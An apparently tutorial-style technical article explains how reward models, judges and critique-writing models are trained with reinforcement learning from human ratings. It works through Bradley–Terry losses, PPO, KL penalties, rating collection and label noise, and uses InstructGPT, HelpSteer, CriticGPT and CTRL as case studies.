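# Training reward models and critics with reinforcement learning from human ratings

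## What reward models and critics are, and where reinforcement learning enters

A reward model scores the outputs of another model, usually to match human preferences. A critic is a language model that reads an output and describes in words what is wrong with it. Developers use both in place of human judgement when people are too slow or too expensive to check every output, and critics also help human reviewers find mistakes they would have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. At first, reward models mostly supplied the reward and were not trained this way themselves. Researchers later applied reinforcement learning to reward models that write out an assessment before scoring, and to critics, using human ratings of critiques.

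### The standard pipeline

In the best-known example of the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate. Contractors then ranked four to nine model-written answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those preferences. In the last step, the assistant answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to raise its scores. This step therefore needed no new human labels. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the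 original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

In a cross-validation test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of contractors whose rankings they had trained on, and 69.6% of the preferences of other contractors. Both figures are close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, which was only about 73%.

### How a scalar reward model learns

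InstructGPT's reward model was a scalar one: text goes in and a single number comes out. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common construction, which attaches a small linear layer to a language model and converts its internal representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a score. Nobody tells the model what the score should be. The human data contain only comparisons, so training needs a formula that connects scores to comparisons, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model:

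$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two outputs, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that a person perceives the true worth of each option plus some random noise and picks whichever looks better. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

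Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the model scores the preferred answer 2 and the rejected one 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the scores were swapped, the predicted chance would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

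Every step from the model's weights to this loss is smooth, so a small change in a weight makes a small change in the score, the gap and the loss. Calculus therefore gives the exact direction in which to move each weight to reduce the loss, and gradient descent moves the weights that way. This process involves no trial and error, so it isn't reinforcement learning. The loss takes three lines of code in Lambert's example, and developers usually make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

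### What changes when the model writes first

A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that writes an assessment and then gives a score or a preference. In the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) attributes the growing popularity of these models to the reasoning ability of recent language models and the more detailed feedback that written critiques provide. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers first built judges by prompting general-purpose models, then by supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse texts), and more recently by reinforcement learning.

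One reason not to keep the Bradley–Terry loss is that an ordinary preference dataset records only that answer A beat answer B. It doesn't record what a good comparison of the two would have said, and many quite different comparisons could be good. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the final labels are available in the data for its own judge.

The other reason is the sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and then a random draw picks one. The probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, but the draw does not: nudge a weight and the model either writes the same word as before or jumps to another. An error in the verdict therefore has no smooth path back through the sampled words that led to it. (The verdict itself is less of a problem. Given a fixed assessment, the probability of the correct verdict is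 differentiable, and supervised training can raise it. What goes untrained is the assessment.)

On paper there is a way round. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for everything the model writes about it, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes $y$, and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. The average reward over everything the model might write is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

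and this is a perfectly smooth function of $\theta$. The trouble is the sum, which runs over every possible text. Zeng and colleagues note that nobody can compute it. Reinforcement learning offers a way to estimate its slope from a handful of samples.

### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. In the standard pipeline, the policy is the assistant, and the reward model scores its outputs. When a judge or critic is trained with reinforcement learning, it becomes the policy, and something else has to score its outputs.

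The estimate rests on an identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting it into the sum gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights and $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}$ is an average over texts that the model itself samples. A few samples now suffice for a rough estimate. Notice too that the formula never differentiates $R$. The reward can be a person's rating, the output of another neural network or a line of code that compares two letters.

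A rough estimate is also a noisy one, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is the reward one would have expected anyway. As Lambert shows, subtracting a baseline that depends only on the input leaves the average gradient unchanged. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the advantage, $\hat{A}$. Per token, the policy-gradient rule is then the one that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take as their starting point:

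$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\big]$$

Here $\hat{g}$ is the estimated gradient, $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the input plus all the text before that token, $\hat{A}_t$ is the token's estimated advantage, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the sampled tokens.

A judge might receive a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, on a kind of comparison it gets right 70% of the time. With a baseline of 0.7, a correct verdict has an advantage of 0.3 and a wrong one −0.7. The update makes every word of an assessment somewhat more likely if the verdict was correct and less likely if it was wrong. This is crude, because a silly sentence in an assessment with the right verdict also becomes more likely, and such accidents cancel out only over many samples.

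### PPO and the value network

Generating text is expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps from each batch of samples. After the first step, though, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote them. The correction is the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model as it stood when it wrote the batch. The ratio starts at 1 and drifts as training raises or lowers the token's probability. Multiplying the advantage by this ratio accounts for the mismatch, but without a limit it can produce destructively large updates. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced and that trained InstructGPT, sets the limit by clipping:

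$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

Training maximises $L^{\text{CLIP}}$. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and Schulman and colleagues suggest $\varepsilon = 0.2$. PPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved far in the desired direction, but can still correct a move in the wrong direction. Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 and its probability has risen from 10% to 13%. The ratio is 1.3 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. Since this is a constant, the gradient is zero and this batch stops raising the token's probability. If the advantage is −1 instead, the two terms are −1.3 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.3, which still depends on the token's probability, so the gradient pushes that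 probability back down.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result on each task 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39, worse than random, without clipping or any other constraint. Such constraints may matter less for language models. Zeng and colleagues relay an argument that gradients in language-model fine-tuning are not noisy enough to justify them, and report that practitioners use both PPO and simpler methods.

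PPO usually takes its baseline from a value network, a second model that reads an unfinished text and predicts how much reward is still to come. Writing $V(s_t)$ for that prediction and $r_t$ for any reward that arrives at token $t$ itself, the simplest advantage estimate is

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

In the simplest estimate, the advantage of a word is the change in the value network's prediction of the reward once that word is written, though implementations generally blend this with estimates that look further ahead. Suppose the prediction is 0.7, the judge writes that a correct program contains a syntax error, and the prediction falls to 0.4. The words that made the false claim get an advantage of −0.3, even if the rest of the assessment is fine. A good value network can therefore identify which part of a text lowered the expected reward, which a single reward at the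 end cannot do. The network learns by minimising the squared gap between its predictions and the rewards that follow, and its targets keep changing because the policy does. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from a copy of the reward model. The value network adds to PPO's memory use, since PPO also has to hold the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model and the reward model, and each of the four may be a large language model. GRPO, a later algorithm, replaces the value network with the average reward of several outputs for the same input.

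The word "critic" has two meanings in this field. Reinforcement-learning texts, including Lambert's and Zeng and colleagues', use it for the value network, which outputs numbers that nobody sees outside training. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a language model that writes critiques for people to read. Anyone who trains a critique-writing model with PPO may well have both in memory at once. From here on, "critic" always means the model that writes critiques.

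### The KL penalty

Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch. It does not stop a long run of small steps from ending somewhere strange. For that, most RLHF adds a cost for moving away from the starting model:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

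Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become twice as likely as the starting model to write some text, the penalty lowers that text's reward by $0.69\,\beta$. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO normally adds it to the loss.

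Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. A learned reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, so a policy that moves too far from the starting model can produce nonsense that scores highly. Zeng and colleagues also give the exact solution of the penalised problem, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by $e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. A critique that the starting model would almost never write therefore needs a very large reward to become common. When a fixed rule supplies the reward, there is no learned reward model to over-optimise, and Lambert observes that many such training runs omit the penalty.

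### Two routes from ratings to reward

None of this machinery specifies where $R$ comes from. For judges and critics, human ratings become reward in two ways.

One approach trains a critic with the standard pipeline used for assistants. People rate the critiques directly, a scalar reward model learns to predict their ratings, and its score is the reward for training the critic. McAleese and colleagues used this approach to train OpenAI's CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in code.

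The other way uses no learned scorer. The judge writes its assessment and a verdict, and a rule compares the verdict with a human label. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues use a positive reward for a match and −1 otherwise, which makes little difference once training has subtracted a baseline. Researchers call this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", a term that also covers training on maths problems. "Verifiable" somewhat overstates the case here, because the rule checks agreement with a person's preference rather than whether an answer is correct, and InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with each other more than a quarter of the time.

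The rule requires much less human work, because it uses the same comparisons that train scalar reward models and nobody has to read what the judge wrote. But because it ignores the judge's reasoning, a judge that guesses between two answers gets full reward half the time, and a correct guess is rewarded as much as a sound argument. A learned reward model can in principle distinguish the two, provided the people who gave the ratings it was trained on could. It can also score text that contains no verdict, such as a list of bugs, which the rule cannot check.

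## Collecting human ratings that can train a model

Both routes start from human judgements, and the question raters are asked limits what a model can learn from their answers. Raters can score one output at a time, rank several, say how much better one output is than another, or explain their reasons in writing. Each kind of answer needs its own training target.

### How answers become training targets

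Individual ratings are the simplest case. If a rater gives an output 4 out of 5, a scalar reward model can learn by regression, minimising the squared difference between its score and 4. A ranking is split into pairs, and the Bradley–Terry loss is applied to each pair. Ranking four critiques gives six pairs. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers at once, which gives up to 36 pairs.

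Preference strength requires a change to the loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked raters whether the preferred answer was slightly better, better or much better, and coded the strength $m$ as 1, 2 or 3. They then compared two ways of using it. With $\Delta = r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$, the losses are

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

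The margin loss pushes the two scores further apart when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating the pair $m$ times in the data. If the current gap is 1 and the rater said "much better", the ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94.

The same raters had also given each answer a helpfulness rating, so the researchers could compare these targets on the same answers. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each target and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with a known better answer. The ordinary and margin losses both reached 91.5%, the scaled loss 92.7%, and regression on helpfulness ratings 93.0%. Regression followed by the scaled loss reached 93.7%. These differences on one benchmark are too small to show which target is best, but there is no reason here to discard either the helpfulness ratings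 or the preference strengths.

When the researchers trained a model to write out the rater's reason and then the verdict, it scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for a version that learned only the verdict. Later work uses such reasons in another way, comparing them with the judge's own reasoning to produce a reward.

### Why ratings agree better within a comparison

A score reflects more than the quality of the output. Some raters are strict, and some tasks make every answer look bad. As a rough model, write

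$$s = q + b + t + e$$

where $s$ is the score, $q$ the quality of the output, $b$ the rater's leniency, $t$ the effect of the task and $e$ random error. When one rater scores two outputs for the same task, $b$ and $t$ are the same in both scores and cancel in the difference. Across raters and tasks they remain, and a 5 from one person may mean less than a 4 from another.

To build CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had contractors score four critiques of the same answer side by side, then compared scores only within each group of four. If one critique got 1 out of 7 for coverage and another got 2, the second counted as more comprehensive, whatever a 2 meant to that contractor.

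Direct comparison also picks up differences that a coarse scale misses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Raters also agreed somewhat more on preferences than on helpfulness ratings. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.843 for preferences, after the researchers removed outlying votes, and 0.791 for helpfulness ratings. Raters saw both answers during both tasks, so these results probably understate the problems with scoring answers in isolation.

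### Learning from individual ratings

A pairwise comparison can't record that both options were bad. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection and proposes learning from individual ratings instead. The experiments used simulated robots, not text. A person watches a single clip of a robot moving and assigns it to one of $n$ classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". A reward model learns to predict the class.

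Plain regression would assume that the step from "bad" to "neutral" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "good". White and colleagues avoid this by taking the class boundaries from the data. They rescale the model's predicted scores to run from 0 to 1 and sort them. If the person called 30% of the clips bad, the boundary goes above the lowest 30% of predictions. For a clip with rescaled score $\tilde{R}$, the probability of class $i$, which lies between boundaries $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$, is

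$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde{R}-B_i)(\tilde{R}-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde{R}-B_j)(\tilde{R}-B_{j+1})}}$$

where $k$ reflects how noisy the ratings are. The product in the exponent is negative only when the score lies between the two boundaries, so that class gets the highest probability. Training minimises the multiclass cross-entropy, $-\log Q_c$, where $c$ is the class the person chose. Suppose the boundaries are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, $k$ is 10 and a clip scores 0.5. The model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.67 and each of the others 0.17. The loss is 0.40 if the person said "neutral" and 1.80 if the person said "good".

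In tests with simulated raters, ratings with five or six classes beat pairwise preferences on a walking task. On a four-legged robot, two or three classes beat them, and adding more made the results worse. In White and colleagues' experiments with people, participants found rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing. The method adapts to how strict a rater is, because it sets the boundaries between classes to match the share of ratings that person puts in each class. Language models normally use large pools of raters, and if those raters shared one set of boundaries, most of this advantage would presumably disappear.

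### CriticGPT and the inserted bugs

Critiques are harder to rate than answers. A rater may have to compare a critique that describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim with one that raises only two minor, accurate points. Raters may also be unable to check an obscure claim, or may overlook an important bug that every critique missed. Many answers have no serious faults, so critiques of them teach a model little. McAleese and colleagues addressed this by paying contractors to insert faults into answers.

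The contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' Python experience. Each took code that ChatGPT had written for a real request, added a subtle bug, and described the bug as they would in a code review. The contractor then ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to find. The researchers updated the critic twice during collection, so contractors tested some bugs against ChatGPT and others against an early CriticGPT.

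The same contractor next rated four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The form asked for a score from 1 to 7 on each of these questions:

- Did the critique point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem?
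- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the other three?

On every question but the last, 4 meant "unsure". The researchers trained the reward model on the overall rating, for which they told contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques. They used the other questions to measure separately how many bugs a critic caught and how many it made up. Contractors also explained their ratings in writing, and more experienced reviewers checked a random sample of the work. One weakness is that people rated their own bug descriptions, usually higher than independent raters did.

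McAleese and colleagues used a modest amount of data, about 7,300 altered answers with three model critiques each and about 5,700 unaltered answers with four each. These counts come from dividing the token totals they report by the average lengths.

Raters agreed more when the code had a known bug. Of the questions on the form, contractors agreed most on whether a critique had caught the inserted bug, and noticeably less on nitpicks, fake problems and coverage. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code was an ordinary low-rated ChatGPT answer with no bug description, but agreed much more when the code had an inserted bug and a description of it. These results fit the researchers' explanation that a known bug gives raters something concrete to check. However, the inserted bugs were also more severe, which may explain some of the difference.

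McAleese and colleagues then trained critics only on comparisons from unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both naturally occurring and inserted bugs. GPT-4 judged them by imitating the human rating process, and the researchers present no human evaluations of them. The researchers suspect that low agreement produced a poor reward model, which then trained a poor critic. This is plausible but untested. Leaving out the altered code may also have reduced the amount of training data, and it certainly removed many examples with a serious fault to find.

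The drawback is that inserted bugs differ from the bugs models make. They are more severe on average and harder for people to spot than the errors contractors had caught in ordinary ChatGPT output. During training, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, which might make the bugs more like natural errors. A developer who copies the method should at least keep a test set of natural errors, as they did.

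### Preference data with written reasons

Most researchers who train judges don't collect their own ratings. One common source is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 pairs of answers from 17 language models. Of these pairs, 46% respond to general requests, 22% involve code, 20% are in languages other than English and 12% cover science and mathematics. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions rated them. Raters needed a relevant degree for science, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual pairs. They could search the internet but not use language models.

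*HelpSteer2-Preference* had three to five people judge each pair of responses independently. They chose among six strengths of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in one or two sentences. They could declare both responses invalid but could not choose a tie, a rule introduced to make them look harder for small differences.

Wang and colleagues handled disagreement mostly by removing it. For each pair, they kept the three votes closest to each other and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points on the scale from −3 to 3. For example, votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would drop the pair. They averaged the remaining votes and did not train the reward model on pairs whose average rounded to zero.

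The resulting kappa is 0.890, but it measures agreement only among votes that the researchers selected for agreeing. For the earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw votes, 0.843 after the same kind of filtering, and 0.878 after removing the near-ties. The filtered labels may well be better for training, but someone planning to collect ratings should expect agreement closer to 0.489 and plan to discard a good part of the data. In HelpSteer2, the near-ties alone made up 22% of the samples.

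The data also reflect who the raters were and what guidelines they read. One company supplied the raters for general, science and code requests, and they mostly rated one response "better" than the other. A different company supplied the raters for multilingual requests, and their ratings clustered around "slightly better". Wang and colleagues think the companies may have trained their raters differently, although the multilingual requests may have been easier. For code, the guidelines told raters to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the code ratings did poorly on benchmarks that test whether it can identify working code. It scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50%.

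Written human reasons for ratings are still scarce. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained its judge on 12,000 examples with human critiques from HelpSteer3, and had to add 48,000 pairs from other datasets that record only a preference. *RightDiff* (2026) also trains on HelpSteer3, and uses the held-out part of that dataset to check a judge's reasoning against what people wrote.

### What wrong labels cost

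Filtering catches disagreement that shows up in the votes, and some wrong labels will survive it. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of binary preference labels is wrong at random, and a judge is right with probability $a$. Its average reward, with 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, is

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)a$$

With 20% of labels wrong, a perfect judge earns the reward only 80% of the time, while a judge that guesses still earns it half the time, so the advantage of being perfect over guessing shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. A 20% error rate is plausible. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and if every disagreement were a random mistake, each contractor would have been wrong on about 16% of pairs.

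More raters help if their mistakes are independent. If each rater is wrong on 20% of pairs, the majority vote is wrong on 10% with three raters and 6% with five.

Whether the remaining noise only slows reinforcement learning or also lowers the final accuracy is in dispute. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a binary reward that is sometimes wrong. In their model, what matters is the quantity

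$$J = 1 - \delta_{\text{FN}} - \delta_{\text{FP}}$$

where $\delta_{\text{FN}}$ is the chance that a correct output gets no reward and $\delta_{\text{FP}}$ the chance that an incorrect one does. Randomly flipping 20% of labels gives $J = 0.6$. As long as $J$ is positive, noise slows learning but the model ends up at the same accuracy; below zero, training makes the model worse. Training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards showed the predicted reversal at zero. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reaches a gloomier result, in which the model still improves on its starting point but settles at a strictly lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards.

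Part of the difference may come from the KL penalty, which Rad and colleagues leave out of their basic model. With a penalty, the policy stops moving when the added reward no longer exceeds the added penalty. Label noise shrinks the reward, so the policy stops sooner. For a judge that starts at 70% accuracy, with a strong penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, the exact solution of the penalised problem is a policy that is right 95% of the time with clean labels and 89% with 20% of them flipped. With a small penalty, the gap nearly vanishes.

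Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that real errors are not the random flips both theories assume, because a wrong label depends on the question and stays wrong each time the model returns to it. They took an earlier dataset of wrong answers to maths problems and removed the 16% that were unsuitable, mostly because they were actually correct. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model using the remaining wrong answers as reference answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all were. When half were wrong, several algorithms designed to handle bad rewards did about as well as plain GRPO. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 examples of translating questions into database queries by hand, and corrected errors in 372. Across five models, training on the original human labels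 gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

None of these experiments involved training a judge, which is probably more vulnerable to wrong labels. A judge has only two verdicts to choose from, so each wrong label gives full reward to the wrong verdict. If all the labels were wrong, a judge that learned them would always prefer the worse answer, which is much worse than losing 9.8%.

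Wrong labels also harm scalar reward models, and an accuracy test can miss the damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, an early public preference dataset from Anthropic, after randomly swapping some of the labels. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved with 16% of labels swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one, but accuracy did not track the gap. The models also relied more on answer length. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, which leaves no information about preference.

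### Disagreement that isn't error

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, checked five real datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels likely to be wrong. It flagged 3.6% of the original HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, which comes from online forums. It seems likely that the tool is also flagging pairs on which reasonable people differ, since a 48% error rate would make SHP's labels barely more accurate than chance.

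*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual votes in two datasets and found that raters favoured different answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples checked by hand, more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, formatting, taste or a request with several fair readings. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the sampled disagreements from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. Yet scalar reward models trained on the same data separated the two answers about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

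One remedy is to train on the share of votes each answer receives. If three of four raters prefer answer A, its target is 0.75, and the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A's score exceeds the other answer's by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. Training on the majority label would keep widening that gap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels of this kind from four datasets with several votes per pair, including HelpSteer3.

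Soft labels don't work as well for a judge trained with a reward for its verdict. A reward of 0.75 for choosing A and 0.25 for choosing B weakens the signal, but the judge still gets the most reward by choosing A every time. To learn that a pair is disputed, it would have to output a probability or a score, and the reward would have to depend on how close that number was to the votes.

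## Training a critic against a reward model learned from ratings

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from June 2024, is the best-documented critic trained on people's ratings of critiques. It reads a programming question and an answer, then writes comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the code.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues used the contractors' ratings to train a reward model that predicted how contractors ranked critiques of the same answer. The critic then wrote new critiques, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the critic to raise the scores.

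Each time someone uses the finished system, it also runs a search called Force Sampling Beam Search, in which the same reward model picks the best of 28 sampled critiques. Most of the headline figures were measured with this search running.

The critic, its reward model and the versions of ChatGPT used for comparison all started from the same GPT-4-family checkpoint. McAleese and colleagues kept the method close to ChatGPT's to see what training specifically on critiques would add. They chose the reward model's training data by how well the model performed on a validation set of critiques. The best mix contained all their critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary preference data as they could train on.

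For PPO, the researchers used only prompts that ask for a critique, taken from the reward model's own dataset. The reward model had already seen these questions and answers, though not the new critiques, so its scores should have been more reliable than on unfamiliar code. Every model got the same prompt, which the researchers had adjusted by hand until ChatGPT followed the required format, so clumsy prompting is unlikely to explain ChatGPT's weaker results.

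The published account doesn't give enough detail to repeat the run. McAleese and colleagues don't report the size of the model, the wording of the prompt, the share of ChatGPT data in the mix or the reward model's accuracy on unseen critiques. They also omit the learning rate, the batch size, the number of PPO updates and the strength of any KL penalty, and they did not release the data.

### The results in 2024

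To test CriticGPT on naturally occurring bugs, McAleese and colleagues used ChatGPT answers that an earlier contractor had marked down for a clear fault. Contractors then compared critiques of these answers. They were given a description of the known fault but not told who or what had written each critique. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons, and to other contractors' in 62.8%, counting ties as half. In its announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI attributes the preference over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and fewer invented problems.

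The human critics spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. They did even worse on inserted bugs, where raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries and some bugs were difficult.

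The researchers also trained smaller models from the same family to compare the benefit of reinforcement learning with the benefit of a larger model. At each size, the critic trained with PPO (without the search) missed fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT prompted for a critique. They extended ChatGPT's trend to larger models and estimated that matching the PPO-trained critic with a larger model would take about 30 times the pre-training compute. They call this estimate naive. It extrapolates well beyond the largest model they trained, and it concerns the kind of bug the critic had trained on.

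### Fewer false claims, but more missed problems

On naturally occurring bugs, the critic trained with PPO alone made fewer false claims than the production version of ChatGPT, but its critiques were less comprehensive.

One explanation is caution. The more claims a critique makes, the likelier it is to include the real bug, and the likelier it is to include a false one. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a report on OpenAI's later code reviewer, write the value of a comment as

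$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct comment avoids, $C_{\text{verification}}$ is the cost of checking it, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the damage from a wrong one. If these are 10, 2 and 4, a comment is worth making only when it is more than 43% likely to be correct. CriticGPT's contractors never wrote down such costs, but their overall ratings implied some, and the reward model learned them. A critic that maximises this reward should leave out its less certain claims.

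The type of bug also mattered. The critic learned not to mention many errors that were rare among the inserted bugs, probably because raters had rarely had a chance to reward comments about them.

McAleese and colleagues also cite the difference in compute, since production ChatGPT had received much more fine-tuning than CriticGPT. For a fairer comparison, they trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its data, with a training length and settings closer to CriticGPT's, and kept the checkpoint that caught the most inserted bugs in validation. The critic trained with PPO alone made fewer false claims and missed fewer problems than this version, even on naturally occurring bugs. So the critique ratings were better training data for a critic than ordinary chat ratings, and the loss of coverage against production ChatGPT doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes critics worse at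 finding bugs.

### CTRL: reward for a successful correction

A critique of code can also earn its reward without any human rater, if it helps another model fix the code. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, call their version of this idea CTRL. A generator writes a program, the critic comments on it, the generator revises it, and the critic gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 if not. The generator's weights stay fixed. In symbols, the critic maximises

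$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y')\big], \qquad c \sim Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y), \quad y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y, c)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the first program, $c$ the critique, $y'$ the revision, $Q_\theta$ the critic and $\pi$ the generator.

The critic's reward depends on two random samples, the critique and the generator's revision, so an excellent critique gets no reward if the generator revises the program badly. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but the value network's predictions were unstable. They suspect that a critique's quality is hard to predict from part of the text because it depends on the whole. They switched to GRPO, sampling eight critiques of the same program and comparing their rewards. If two of the eight lead to a passing program, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives those two critiques an advantage of 1.73 and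 the others −0.58. If none of the eight leads to a passing program, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.
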